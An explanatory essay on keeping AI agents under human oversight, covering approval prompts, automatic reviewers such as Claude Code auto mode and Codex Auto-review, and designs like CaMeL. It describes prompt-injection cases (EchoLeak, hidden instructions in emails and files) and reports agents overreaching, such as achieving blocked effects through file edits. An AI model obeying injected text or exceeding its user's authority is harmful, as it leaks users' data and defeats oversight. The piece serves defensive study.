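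It isn't clear why people approved more after writing rules. Selection explains some of it, because those who objected most to an action could rule it out in advance and never see the prompt. But 60% of all overreaching actions went ahead in this group, whether or not anyone was asked, compared with 40% in the first. Perhaps people who have just told an assistant to ask first feel that they have already been careful, though Yan did not test this.

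Both of the actions that read private information were overreach, so the stricter choice, "never", would have blocked them without disrupting any task. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, and 23 chose "ask". They couldn't know which actions would come up, so keeping the decision open was understandable. But participants did not always stick to their stated preferences. When the software asked about 56 actions that they had said before the simulation the assistant should never take, they approved 24.

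The main result holds despite a weakness in the study's design. Yan first assigned people to the groups at random but later recruited more for the rules group alone. Among the first 100 submissions, before this extra recruitment, the gap between the rules and asking about everything was 25.0 points.

The result is harder to apply to attacks, because the assistant overreached on its own and some of what it did was arguably helpful. In the rules group, the software asked 31 people about phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and all of them agreed. A user might reasonably welcome that call, but nobody would want their bank records sent to a stranger. The study therefore shows how easily people let an assistant expand its task, but doesn't estimate how often they would approve a theft.

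It also gives no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful. The second group saw eight fewer prompts than the first and approved slightly more overreach. This doesn't contradict Turan, because neither group saw enough prompts to exceed a capacity of 25.

Yan suggests that software could detect repeated approvals and offer a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient. But software practitioners interviewed and surveyed by Salerno and colleagues described approving requests out of habit or to meet a deadline, so repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference. The survey also suggests that many people want better rules, even if they would write poor ones. Of the respondents, 56.1% wanted finer control over what an agent may do, and 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked every time.

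### Approving the plan

An agent can also ask for approval of its whole plan before it begins. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found developers drafting plans with their agents and supplying partial solutions, partly to make the later work easier to check. Wang, Li and Tian list Devin, a coding agent, among the systems whose users approve the plan instead of each step.

Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single requests, but the 39% rate that Anthropic reports for plans doesn't show whether they reject the right ones. Suppose 5% of plans contain something harmful. Users would reject about 39% of all plans if they rejected every harmful plan and 36% of the harmless ones, or if they approved every harmful plan and rejected 41% of the harmless ones. Many rejections are probably requests for a different approach, which are useful but have little to do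 with safety.

A plan also comes too early to reveal most indirect prompt injections. An office manager could sensibly approve a plan to read and summarise forty messages, because the agent has not yet read the newsletter that contains a hidden instruction. The approval would help later only if other software prevented the agent from departing from the plan.

Plans have a clear advantage in letting people reject a whole approach. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from Codex while debugging a program. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish refusing one action, such as reading a password file, from ruling out anything that would require the password.

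### Checking partway through

Software could stop for a check at a few chosen points, rather than asking the user to approve only the plan or every step. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modelled which points would save the user the most time. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A user who checks only at the end may have to search all ten steps for the first error and then wait for the agent to redo everything after it. The model compares the time each check takes with the time it is likely to save on searching and redoing.

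The researchers tested the schedule with 48 people who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Intermediate checks cut the average time per task by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The checks cut task time by about 29% when the agent made its error early, but added 4.5% when the error came late.

This is good evidence that people will accept interruptions that save them work. It is weaker evidence about security, because the model counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo a faulty step. An agent can't take back a document it has sent to a stranger. The model also schedules fewer checks as the agent becomes more accurate, so an agent that rarely makes mistakes of its own would get little supervision, even if a hostile email could still mislead it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions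 require checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

People also miss some errors when they do check. In a preliminary study with eight people, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Some had noticed something looked wrong but expected the agent to correct itself.

### Showing what an approval would do

In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, prompts often showed a command without its effect on the user's files. Hossain and colleagues tested whether people decide better when a prompt describes the consequences. Each of their 80 unpaid volunteers used one of four designs and made 12 decisions, half of them about malicious requests.

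The simplest design showed a short description of the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done. The fourth had the same facts as the third but connected them. In the invoice example, it quoted the user's restriction to summary totals and stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Participants still had to judge for themselves that this broke the restriction.

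| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact action, instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The approval rate for unsafe requests fell by more than half from the first design to the last, while the rate for safe requests fell by only about six percentage points, so people did not simply refuse everything. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further. The last design had an adjusted improvement of 7.9 points over the one before it, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration, so it includes no effect.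 For violations that depended on several earlier steps, both designs had 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

These are the most encouraging results for approval prompts, but the conditions favoured the reviewers. They had no work of their own to finish, and every other request they saw was malicious. Real users would see far fewer malicious requests, and the research on rare targets suggests that they would miss a larger share of them.

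The software also has to work out the consequence before displaying it. In a separate test, the researchers' monitoring software detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%). A confident statement that leaves out the harmful part could be worse than none, because users may trust it and stop looking. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should show people wrong or incomplete statements to see whether they notice.

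More informative prompts also take longer to read. At 33.2 seconds each, 200 prompts a day would take about 111 minutes, compared with 54 minutes for the short descriptions. Few people would spend that long, so informative prompts are practical only if the software asks much less often.

### Looking only where the agent looks

Even a clear question can draw attention away from something more important. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied people supervising an agent that operates websites through the screen, as Operator does. The websites contained 16 kinds of "dark patterns", designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a box ticked in advance. The setup is closer to an attack than those in Yan's or Zhou and colleagues' studies, because someone else had designed the pages to mislead.

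Tang and colleagues report that in 14 of the 16 tasks, supervisors were less likely to be manipulated than people who used the websites themselves. But their figures show a clear improvement in only 10 tasks and no change in four, where both groups avoided the manipulation every time. Supervisors did worse in the other two. The groups were small, so the results for individual tasks are uncertain.

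Supervisors often avoided manipulation without recognising it because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. They also reported noticing fewer dark patterns than people working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, and thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. When the agent asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order, participants almost always examined what it was about to do. But Tang and colleagues warn that confirmations can become "blind approvals" if users can't see what the agent inspected and which options it considered.

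Some participants wanted a different kind of question. One asked for the agent's top three choices, so they could pick one before confirming. Choosing a product probably takes more thought than clicking "allow", and this kind of question would suit decisions that depend on the user's taste. It would be less useful against an injected instruction, because the agent is unlikely to present that instruction as one of the options.

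### When reading doesn't count as an action

All these designs depend on the software recognising when the agent is about to do something a person might want to refuse. In EchoLeak, the software did not require approval to read the email or load the image. Sending a reviewer fewer requests would have made no difference, because the software made none. A user who approved a plan to summarise the week's mail would also have approved reading the email, and without a prompt, the software had nowhere to describe the consequences.

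Rules have the same gap. In Yan's study, five of the 18 actions fell outside the four categories and ran automatically, whatever the participants had chosen. A rule against accessing private information could stop an assistant from reading email, but then the assistant couldn't summarise email either.

People also tend to regard reading as safe, although read-only access is enough to let a hostile message into the context. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of practitioners said they were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. A web request that looks like reading can also send data out. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested designs that tie each approval to an action's actual effect. In a set of tasks based on the chat program Slack, the attacks that still succeeded used web requests that needed no approval.

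## Can an automatic reviewer take the person's place?

Even a good approval prompt depends on someone reading it. Vendors increasingly let an automatic reviewer decide instead. In the experiment described earlier, Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while people blocked 13.6%. But those commands were more obvious than an attacker's need to be, and many of an assistant's own mistakes are actions that would have been fine if the user had asked for them.

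### Training the model and filtering what it reads

Vendors usually apply two other defences before they review actions. They train the model to ignore instructions in outside content, and they run classifiers that look for such instructions before the model acts on them.

Training has improved. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resists injected instructions better than Sonnet 4.6. In June 2026, it reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

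But a model trained to resist one style of attack may still ignore its user's limits. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Llama 3.3, an open model, with SecAlign, a version trained to resist injection. They asked each model only to summarise some emails. When an email claimed that the assistant had authority to reply, Llama replied 54% of the time and SecAlign 88%. Both models replied almost as often to emails that made no such claim, so their main failing was ignoring the limits of the request. Neither model obeyed any of 4,300 more conventional attacks, but SecAlign reported only 55% of them as suspicious, while Llama reported 90%. Current commercial models may behave quite differently.

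Classifiers that screen incoming content have a mixed record. Microsoft's did not stop the emails in EchoLeak and ReLeak. Microsoft has also released data from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge in which people attacked a test email assistant. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) analysed 461,640 submissions. About half got past the defences, but the assistant usually took no action afterwards. Only 0.72% of all submissions, which is still about 3,300, achieved everything the attacker wanted.

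Hashmi and colleagues also trained their own detectors. One predicted which emails would get the assistant to use a tool. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.53 when the training and test emails came from the same mixture, but 0.08 when it was trained on the challenge's first phase and tested on the second. Another detector flagged 65% of a set of harmless texts that contained suspicious-looking words. Adding similar texts to its training reduced that to 0.6%. These were simple detectors based on words and characters. A large vendor can build better ones, but any vendor has to train detectors on past attacks and then use them against new ones.

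Some hostile emails contain no suspicious wording to detect. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection classifier, on pairs of emails that differed only in whether they claimed the assistant was authorised to act. They measured how often the classifier would rate a random email with the claim as more suspicious than a random one without it. The two versions scored 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing would score 0.5. A classifier that reads only the email has no information about what the user has authorised. A reviewer that is given the user's request can at least compare the proposed action with it.

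### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's automatic reviewer is part of auto mode, which *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced as a research preview for Team customers. While fixing a program for a developer, Claude Code might read a file that tells it to send the project's passwords to an outside address.

A classifier first scans the file. If the text looks like an attempt to take control, the software adds a warning to Claude's context, but Claude still receives the file. If Claude follows the instruction anyway, it proposes a command to send the passwords.

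The software then checks the developer's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode ignores very broad permissions, such as permission to run any Python program. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, most read-only actions and edits to files in the working folder go ahead without review, with exceptions for some sensitive files. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including the command to send the passwords.

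The reviewer is a second model, by default Claude Sonnet 5. It receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and Claude's tool calls other than simple lookups. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations or the contents of files and web pages Claude has read. Anthropic left out the explanations so that Claude could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and the contents so that hostile text could not reach the reviewer. In the example, the reviewer doesn't need to see the hostile file to notice that nobody asked Claude to send passwords anywhere.

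With this design, if Claude proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether Claude found the job's name in a search result or made it up.

The review has two stages. First, a fast check gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model goes over the same information again, this time with reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, published in March 2026, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted.

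When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and approval prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. When nobody is available to answer, Claude Code now refuses the action and keeps working, whereas in March it stopped at these limits.

The return to manual approval protects against an agent that keeps trying actions the reviewer blocks. It doesn't help when the reviewer allows a harmful action, because only blocks count towards the limits, and *q*, the chance that anyone asks a person first, is then zero.

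An agent may also get more than one try. If the reviewer missed 17% of harmful attempts, and each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of three got through would be:

1 − 0.83³ = 0.43, or 43%

A reviewer's miss rate for one action can understate the risk from an agent that keeps trying after a block. In practice, however, repeated attempts are unlikely to be independent, and Claude has instructions not to work around a block.

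### From programmers to everyone else

Anthropic has extended auto mode since August. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode became Claude Code's usual starting mode on every plan. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week.

Office managers as well as programmers are therefore now likely to use it. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes how it works in a browser. Claude still needs explicit permission to grant authorisations or enter potentially sensitive information into a website. Some actions are off limits in every mode, including making purchases, permanently deleting emails, and carrying out instructions from emails or web content. The last ban depends on the system's ability to recognise such instructions, and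 recognising them is the original problem.

The guide also warns that "no mode replaces your judgment" and advises users to watch closely when work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. The advice is sensible, but such work makes up much of what an office manager would want an email assistant to do, and people turn on automatic approval so that they don't have to watch closely.

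### Codex puts the reviewer at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access by default. To do anything outside those limits, it has to ask. OpenAI's Auto-review sends these requests to another Codex agent instead of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

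| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. The approval rates of the reviewer (99%) and Claude Code's users (97%) are both poor guides to the quality of their decisions.

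OpenAI's tests with invented dangerous cases are more informative. When no attacker was involved, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions that went too far. It refused 99.3% of injection attacks that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI included other injection attacks, such as ones that deleted or altered data, the figure fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that many of the additional misses were not serious enough to block, often in the researchers' own judgement, so part of the drop depends on how serious an action must be before the reviewer should refuse it.

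According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer usually sees relevant tool outputs as well as the user's messages and Codex's visible updates, so it can check where a file name or an address came from. Anthropic's reviewer often can't. But OpenAI's reviewer may also read the hostile text that misled the agent. Anthropic found that its own reviewer did worse at catching excessive actions when it could see tool outputs and Claude's messages. This is evidence for leaving them out, though one company's test of one reviewer isn't conclusive.

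Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that human and automated testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Auto-review also never checks what happens inside the sandbox. A reviewer that checks only tool calls would also have missed EchoLeak, because the data left through an image rather than a tool call.

### No successes in 720 tries

The best result for auto mode against injection comes from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to test both companies' coding agents. It used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, with ten attempts at each. A successful attack would have caused serious harm outside the test, such as fraud or theft of sensitive data.

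| Model | Automatic reviewer | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | On | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Anthropic's latest models | Off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | On | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Off | 19.03% |

The second row suggests that the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, although Anthropic presents these results as evidence for auto mode. If the average covers the same three models, 0.09% is two successes in 2,160 tries, and the reviewer and the scan of incoming content could have prevented only those two. OpenAI's reviewer had far more successful attacks to prevent, and it cut the number on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 69%, from 137 to 42.

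The comparison between the companies also needs some caution. Trajectory Labs built its own browser connection for the test, so neither company's usual browser safeguards applied, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Zero successes doesn't mean a zero success rate. If each try has a chance *p* of success, and the tries are independent, the chance of no successes in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make this chance 5%:

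*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 720 independent tries, the bound is 0.42%. But ten tries at the same scenario are not independent, because a model that resists the first will probably resist the others. If only the 72 scenarios are independent, the bound rises to 4.1%.

Older data suggest that repeated tries are far from independent. VentureBeat reported figures that Anthropic released in February 2026 for attacks on a model operating a computer through its screen. Without additional safeguards, a single try succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th try. If the tries had been independent, the rate would have reached 98% after only 20. Attacks on some targets evidently kept failing, so the bound of about 4% is the safer one to use. A low rate for a single try can also be misleading, because even with safeguards, 57.1% of the attacks had succeeded by the 200th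 try.

Neither bound applies to an attacker who adapts. The attacks in the Trajectory Labs test had been tuned against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody adjusted them after they failed against the newer ones. In a test by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, the original emails got an assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised message in 0.67% of 150 scenarios. When another model could rewrite the emails after each failure, the attack eventually succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios. Sonnet 4.6 is older than the models Trajectory Labs tested, and it had no separate reviewer, so these results don't predict how auto mode would do. They do show that an assistant that resists nearly every fixed attack can still fail in almost every scenario when the attacker adapts.

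Within three weeks of Anthropic's announcement, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a working attack on auto mode, according to Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. Anthropic reportedly responded that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and that isolation and network controls provide the real security boundary (Crosley, *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*). That position is reasonable, but much more modest than what Cat Wu of Anthropic had said shortly before the launch, that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack".

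### When the instructions are unclear

Anthropic says it tuned the reviewer mainly to catch overreach and honest mistakes rather than injection. The company's most direct evidence on overreach is the 17% miss rate, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

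In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the reviewer's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm.

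Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests to test auto mode. In each, the user's goal was clear but the target, scope or level of risk was not. The tasks included deleting old branches of a project and cancelling jobs. Claude took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that exceeded the user's authority.

Part of the failure came from actions that were never sent to the reviewer. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. When the usual command for a task wasn't available, Claude sometimes got the same effect by editing a file.

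The other 160 actions went to the reviewer, which missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones. It blocked the remaining 29.7%, but also blocked 31.9% of the authorised actions, so on these requests it was no better than chance at telling the two apart.

Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose unusually ambiguous requests. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the agent ran on Sonnet 4.6, and another Claude model labelled the actions, with some human checking. Anthropic has since changed the default reviewing model and the rules. But when a request is ambiguous, a person has an advantage that a better model can't easily remove, because the user knows which branches they meant, while the reviewer has to infer it from what they typed.

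The reviewer also gives a lot of weight to what the user types. In *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences that limit an agent's permissions, auto mode blocked some incorrect actions when the agent proposed them, but allowed every one the researchers tried when the instruction was in the user's own message. This is mostly what users want, but it also means that if an assistant's misleading summary persuades an employee to request a change to a supplier's bank details, the reviewer may treat the request as authorisation.

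Two further results favour auto mode, with qualifications. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve the reviewer, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes attacks Anthropic had already seen. The reviewer also improved on a separate set that Anthropic had not seen, where it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

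Anthropic also had a model rate the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they don't establish which mode is safer overall. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the auto mode ones. Manual approval would then have 63 seriously harmful sessions and auto mode would have 72, even though auto mode had the lower percentage. People who choose their own mode might also keep manual approval for riskier work, which would make it look worse than it is. Longer sessions in auto mode could bias the comparison the other way.

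### Could injection be impossible to prevent?

Better training and better reviewers might eventually stop almost every attack, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that an assistant acting entirely on its own will always face a trade-off. They draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy according to which sharing information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the situation. Those norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is, and on what terms it may be shared. They extend the theory from sharing information to taking any action. An attacker can then succeed by misrepresenting one of these facts, without writing anything that looks like a command.

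The core of the argument is short. In the earlier example of the travel refund, the situation in which the department head's approval is real and the one in which an attacker made it up may look identical, even to an assistant that has checked everything it can. If it pays with probability *p*, then:

chance of paying the attacker = *p*

chance of refusing the genuine request = 1 − *p*

When attackers' requests look the same as genuine ones, the share of attackers an assistant pays and the share of genuine requests it refuses always add up to 1. An assistant that pays only 1% of the attackers must refuse 99% of the genuine requests. A more intelligent model can't avoid this, because it would still lack the information needed to tell them apart.

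The argument's weak point is how often such pairs of situations occur. The proof assumes they exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that this depends on what the assistant can verify, for example through cryptographic proof of a sender's identity, outside records or asking the user. An assistant that can look up the approval in the finance system no longer faces two identical situations. The researchers expect such ambiguity to become more common as assistants become more autonomous, but they don't measure how often it occurs now.

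The vendors' best reply is to accept the trade-off and favour safety. Anthropic's reviewer doesn't see incoming emails or files, so an approval that appears only in an email can't authorise an action, even if it is genuine. Only the user's own words, or rules set in advance, can do that. The reviewer will occasionally refuse an action unnecessarily, but in Anthropic's tests on its own staff's coding work, auto mode refused only 0.4% of harmless actions.

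Another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments supports this reply. They gave assistants email threads containing one request the user had authorised and an unauthorised request to contact an outsider. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that outside messages needed their approval, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the other two models never contacted the outsider.

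I find that convincing for coding, where the user normally supplies the goal and outside text rarely needs to authorise anything.

An automatic reviewer is a less convincing substitute for the person when the assistant handles email, because that job is largely to act on messages from other people. The more strictly the reviewer ignores those messages, the more often the user has to step in and confirm that a colleague's request is genuine.

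There is little disagreement that automatic reviewers will miss some attacks. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect reviewers like theirs to provide firm guarantees, and Google's security team has also said that injection can't be solved permanently. People disagree about how many attacks will still succeed and how much harm they can do. A success rate of one attack in a thousand might be tolerable for an assistant that drafts text, but not for one that anyone can email as often as they like.

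### Does an automatic reviewer count as human oversight?

When an automatic reviewer allows an action, no person sees it before it happens, so the review is not a human checkpoint, however accurate it is. The title of OpenAI's account of Auto-review includes the words "without synchronous human oversight".

People arguably still supervise indirectly, by writing the rules the reviewer applies and by setting limits in conversation, such as telling Claude not to publish anything until they have looked at it. A company's directors oversee its spending in a similar way, without approving each invoice, but they can ask to see the invoices, and a policy they adopt stays in force. However, Anthropic warns that auto mode can lose a limit stated in conversation, because the software shortens long conversations and may remove the message that contained it. A written rule that forbids the action doesn't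 have this weakness.

The reviewer can also overrule the person. In Codex, a user can approve one retry of an action that Auto-review has refused, but the retry goes back to the reviewer, which may refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. This could protect a user whom an attacker has deceived, but it is hard to call it human oversight when the reviewer's refusal stands unless the user changes the settings.

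Manual approval still isn't the better choice. People who approve almost everything are formally a human check but provide little protection, and on the evidence so far, a good automatic reviewer stops more clearly dangerous actions than they do. A vendor that publishes its tests can fairly claim that its reviewer provides this protection, but not that a person approved what the assistant did.

Users can combine automatic review with human approval. Even in auto mode, Claude Code asks a person about any action covered by an "ask" rule. Organisations can require the same for particular connectors, which link Claude to outside services. An office could let the reviewer handle routine work but require a person's approval for outgoing mail, provided the mail goes through a tool the rule covers.

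## Which limits hold when nobody is watching?

An automatic reviewer has to judge each action, and some of its judgements will be wrong. A fixed limit doesn't depend on a model's judgement, so it holds however persuasive a hostile email is. For example, a program with no network connection can't send a file to a stranger, even if an attacker fully controls the model that runs it.

The best place for such a limit depends on what an attacker needs. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three properties that together let someone steal data through an assistant: access to private data, exposure to untrusted input, and an outbound channel, which is any route for data to leave the assistant's environment. EchoLeak had all three. Copilot had access to the employee's mail and files, the stranger's email was the untrusted input, and the image that the app loaded from outside was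 the outbound channel. If any one of these had been missing, the theft would have failed even if Copilot had followed every instruction in the email.

Willison lists leaks of this kind in more than a dozen products and says vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outbound channel. Those fixes don't help people who connect their own tools, because tools that are safe separately may have all three properties when combined, and an email tool can have all three by itself. Willison also scorns filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

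### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it can process untrusted input;
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

The last property is broader than Willison's outbound channel, and should be, because an agent can do harm by deleting a mailbox without sending anything. An agent may also exchange one property for another as it works. In Meta's example, it does research on the open web, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems.

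Some tasks need all three properties at once, and for these Meta requires supervision, by human approval or "another reliable means of validation". So under the rule, the most dangerous cases go back to the person. Even if an agent asks before every harmful action, the stop rate is no higher than *c*. This was 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment and about 76% with the best prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested, under much easier conditions. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning.

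The Rule of Two can also depend on human approval in a less visible way. Meta describes an email assistant that complies because it lacks the third property, but the assistant can still email anyone once a person has checked the draft. A buyer who hears that an assistant follows the rule should therefore ask whether software or a person enforces the restriction.

### One mailbox, three ways to restrict it

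Suppose the office manager's assistant can read the whole mailbox, search the web and send replies. The newsletter now contains a hidden request for the contents of the other thirty-nine messages.

To remove untrusted input, the software could show the assistant only mail from approved senders. The newsletter wouldn't reach the model, and the assistant could still summarise and answer the other messages. But it would miss a new client's first enquiry, or a message from a supplier using a new address. Even approved senders aren't entirely safe, since a colleague might forward the newsletter or a criminal might take over a client's account.

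A mail assistant without access to private data could do little more than summarise a newsletter that the manager pasted in. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement that gives part of the same protection. A separate copy of the model reads each message, so the copy that reads the newsletter has no other mail to leak. Each copy may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no to whether the message needs a reply today. Text in the newsletter could cause it to be marked as urgent, but couldn't affect how the assistant treats anything else. The manager would get a sorted list instead of a summary, and the assistant couldn't answer a question that required comparing two messages.

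The software would remove the outbound channel by blocking outgoing messages, web requests, and images and links in the answer. The assistant could then read all forty messages and write a full summary, but the manager would have to send the replies and look things up. Of the three restrictions, this is the least limiting for someone who mainly wants a summary. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, likewise considers the outbound channel by far the easiest property to restrict without making an assistant much less useful. The hidden line could still distort the summary.

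### CaMeL: plan first, read later

An assistant that reads and answers mail from strangers can't completely give up any of the three properties. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, instead limits what untrusted text can influence. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with the example of a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

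1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address from it, and sends the reminder to that address.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the address. The software stores the address under a name, and the planning model can refer to that name but never sees what it stands for.
3. The software running the program records where each value came from. It treats the address as untrusted because it came from an email that anyone could have written.
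4. Before each tool call, the software checks a rule. Fetching email is always allowed. Sending is allowed if the recipient is trusted, and otherwise the software can ask the user.

This resembles the parameterised query that protects databases from SQL injection. The email can't add a step to forward the inbox, because the plan was complete before any model read the email, but it can still supply the wrong address. Willison, who proposed the two-model arrangement in 2023, accepts that it left this gap. CaMeL closes the gap by tracking the data and checking its use against rules. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection reaching the second model can change only a stored value, and the rules govern what the program may do with that value.

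CaMeL still uses approval prompts, but only for cases such as an unfamiliar address. Somebody also has to write the rules. Willison is nervous about leaving that to users, and Yan's study suggests he is right, because the people who set their own rules ended up with the least protection.

### What CaMeL costs and what it stops

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where a main agent delegates work to specialised ones. Its co-author Ilia Shumailov had also worked on the original CaMeL. On 112 industrial asset-management tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures came from settling the plan before seeing any data. When a CaMeL agent finds something unexpected, it can follow only the paths already in its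 program and can't add a step as an ordinary agent would.

The security tests used a different set of tasks, with 949 attack cases for each model and design. The last column shows multi-CaMeL, the paper's own successor to CaMeL.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
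| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The researchers turned off the rules about data, so these results reflect only the separation of planning and reading. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so in this test CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks without improving security. But the attacks were a fixed set, so the result is weak evidence about how the model would fare against an attacker who adapts. CaMeL's main benefit is that the plan should also hold against attacks nobody has thought of yet, which a test of known attacks can't measure. Whether that benefit is worth a 13-point drop in completed tasks depends on what the assistant can access.

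The few attacks that got past CaMeL exploited the handover between agents. When one agent passes work to another, the second treats the message as its user's request, so any untrusted text in the message becomes part of its instructions. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a system emailed job applicants' details to an outside address even though every agent in it used CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and data separately. This lowered scores on the asset-management tasks by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

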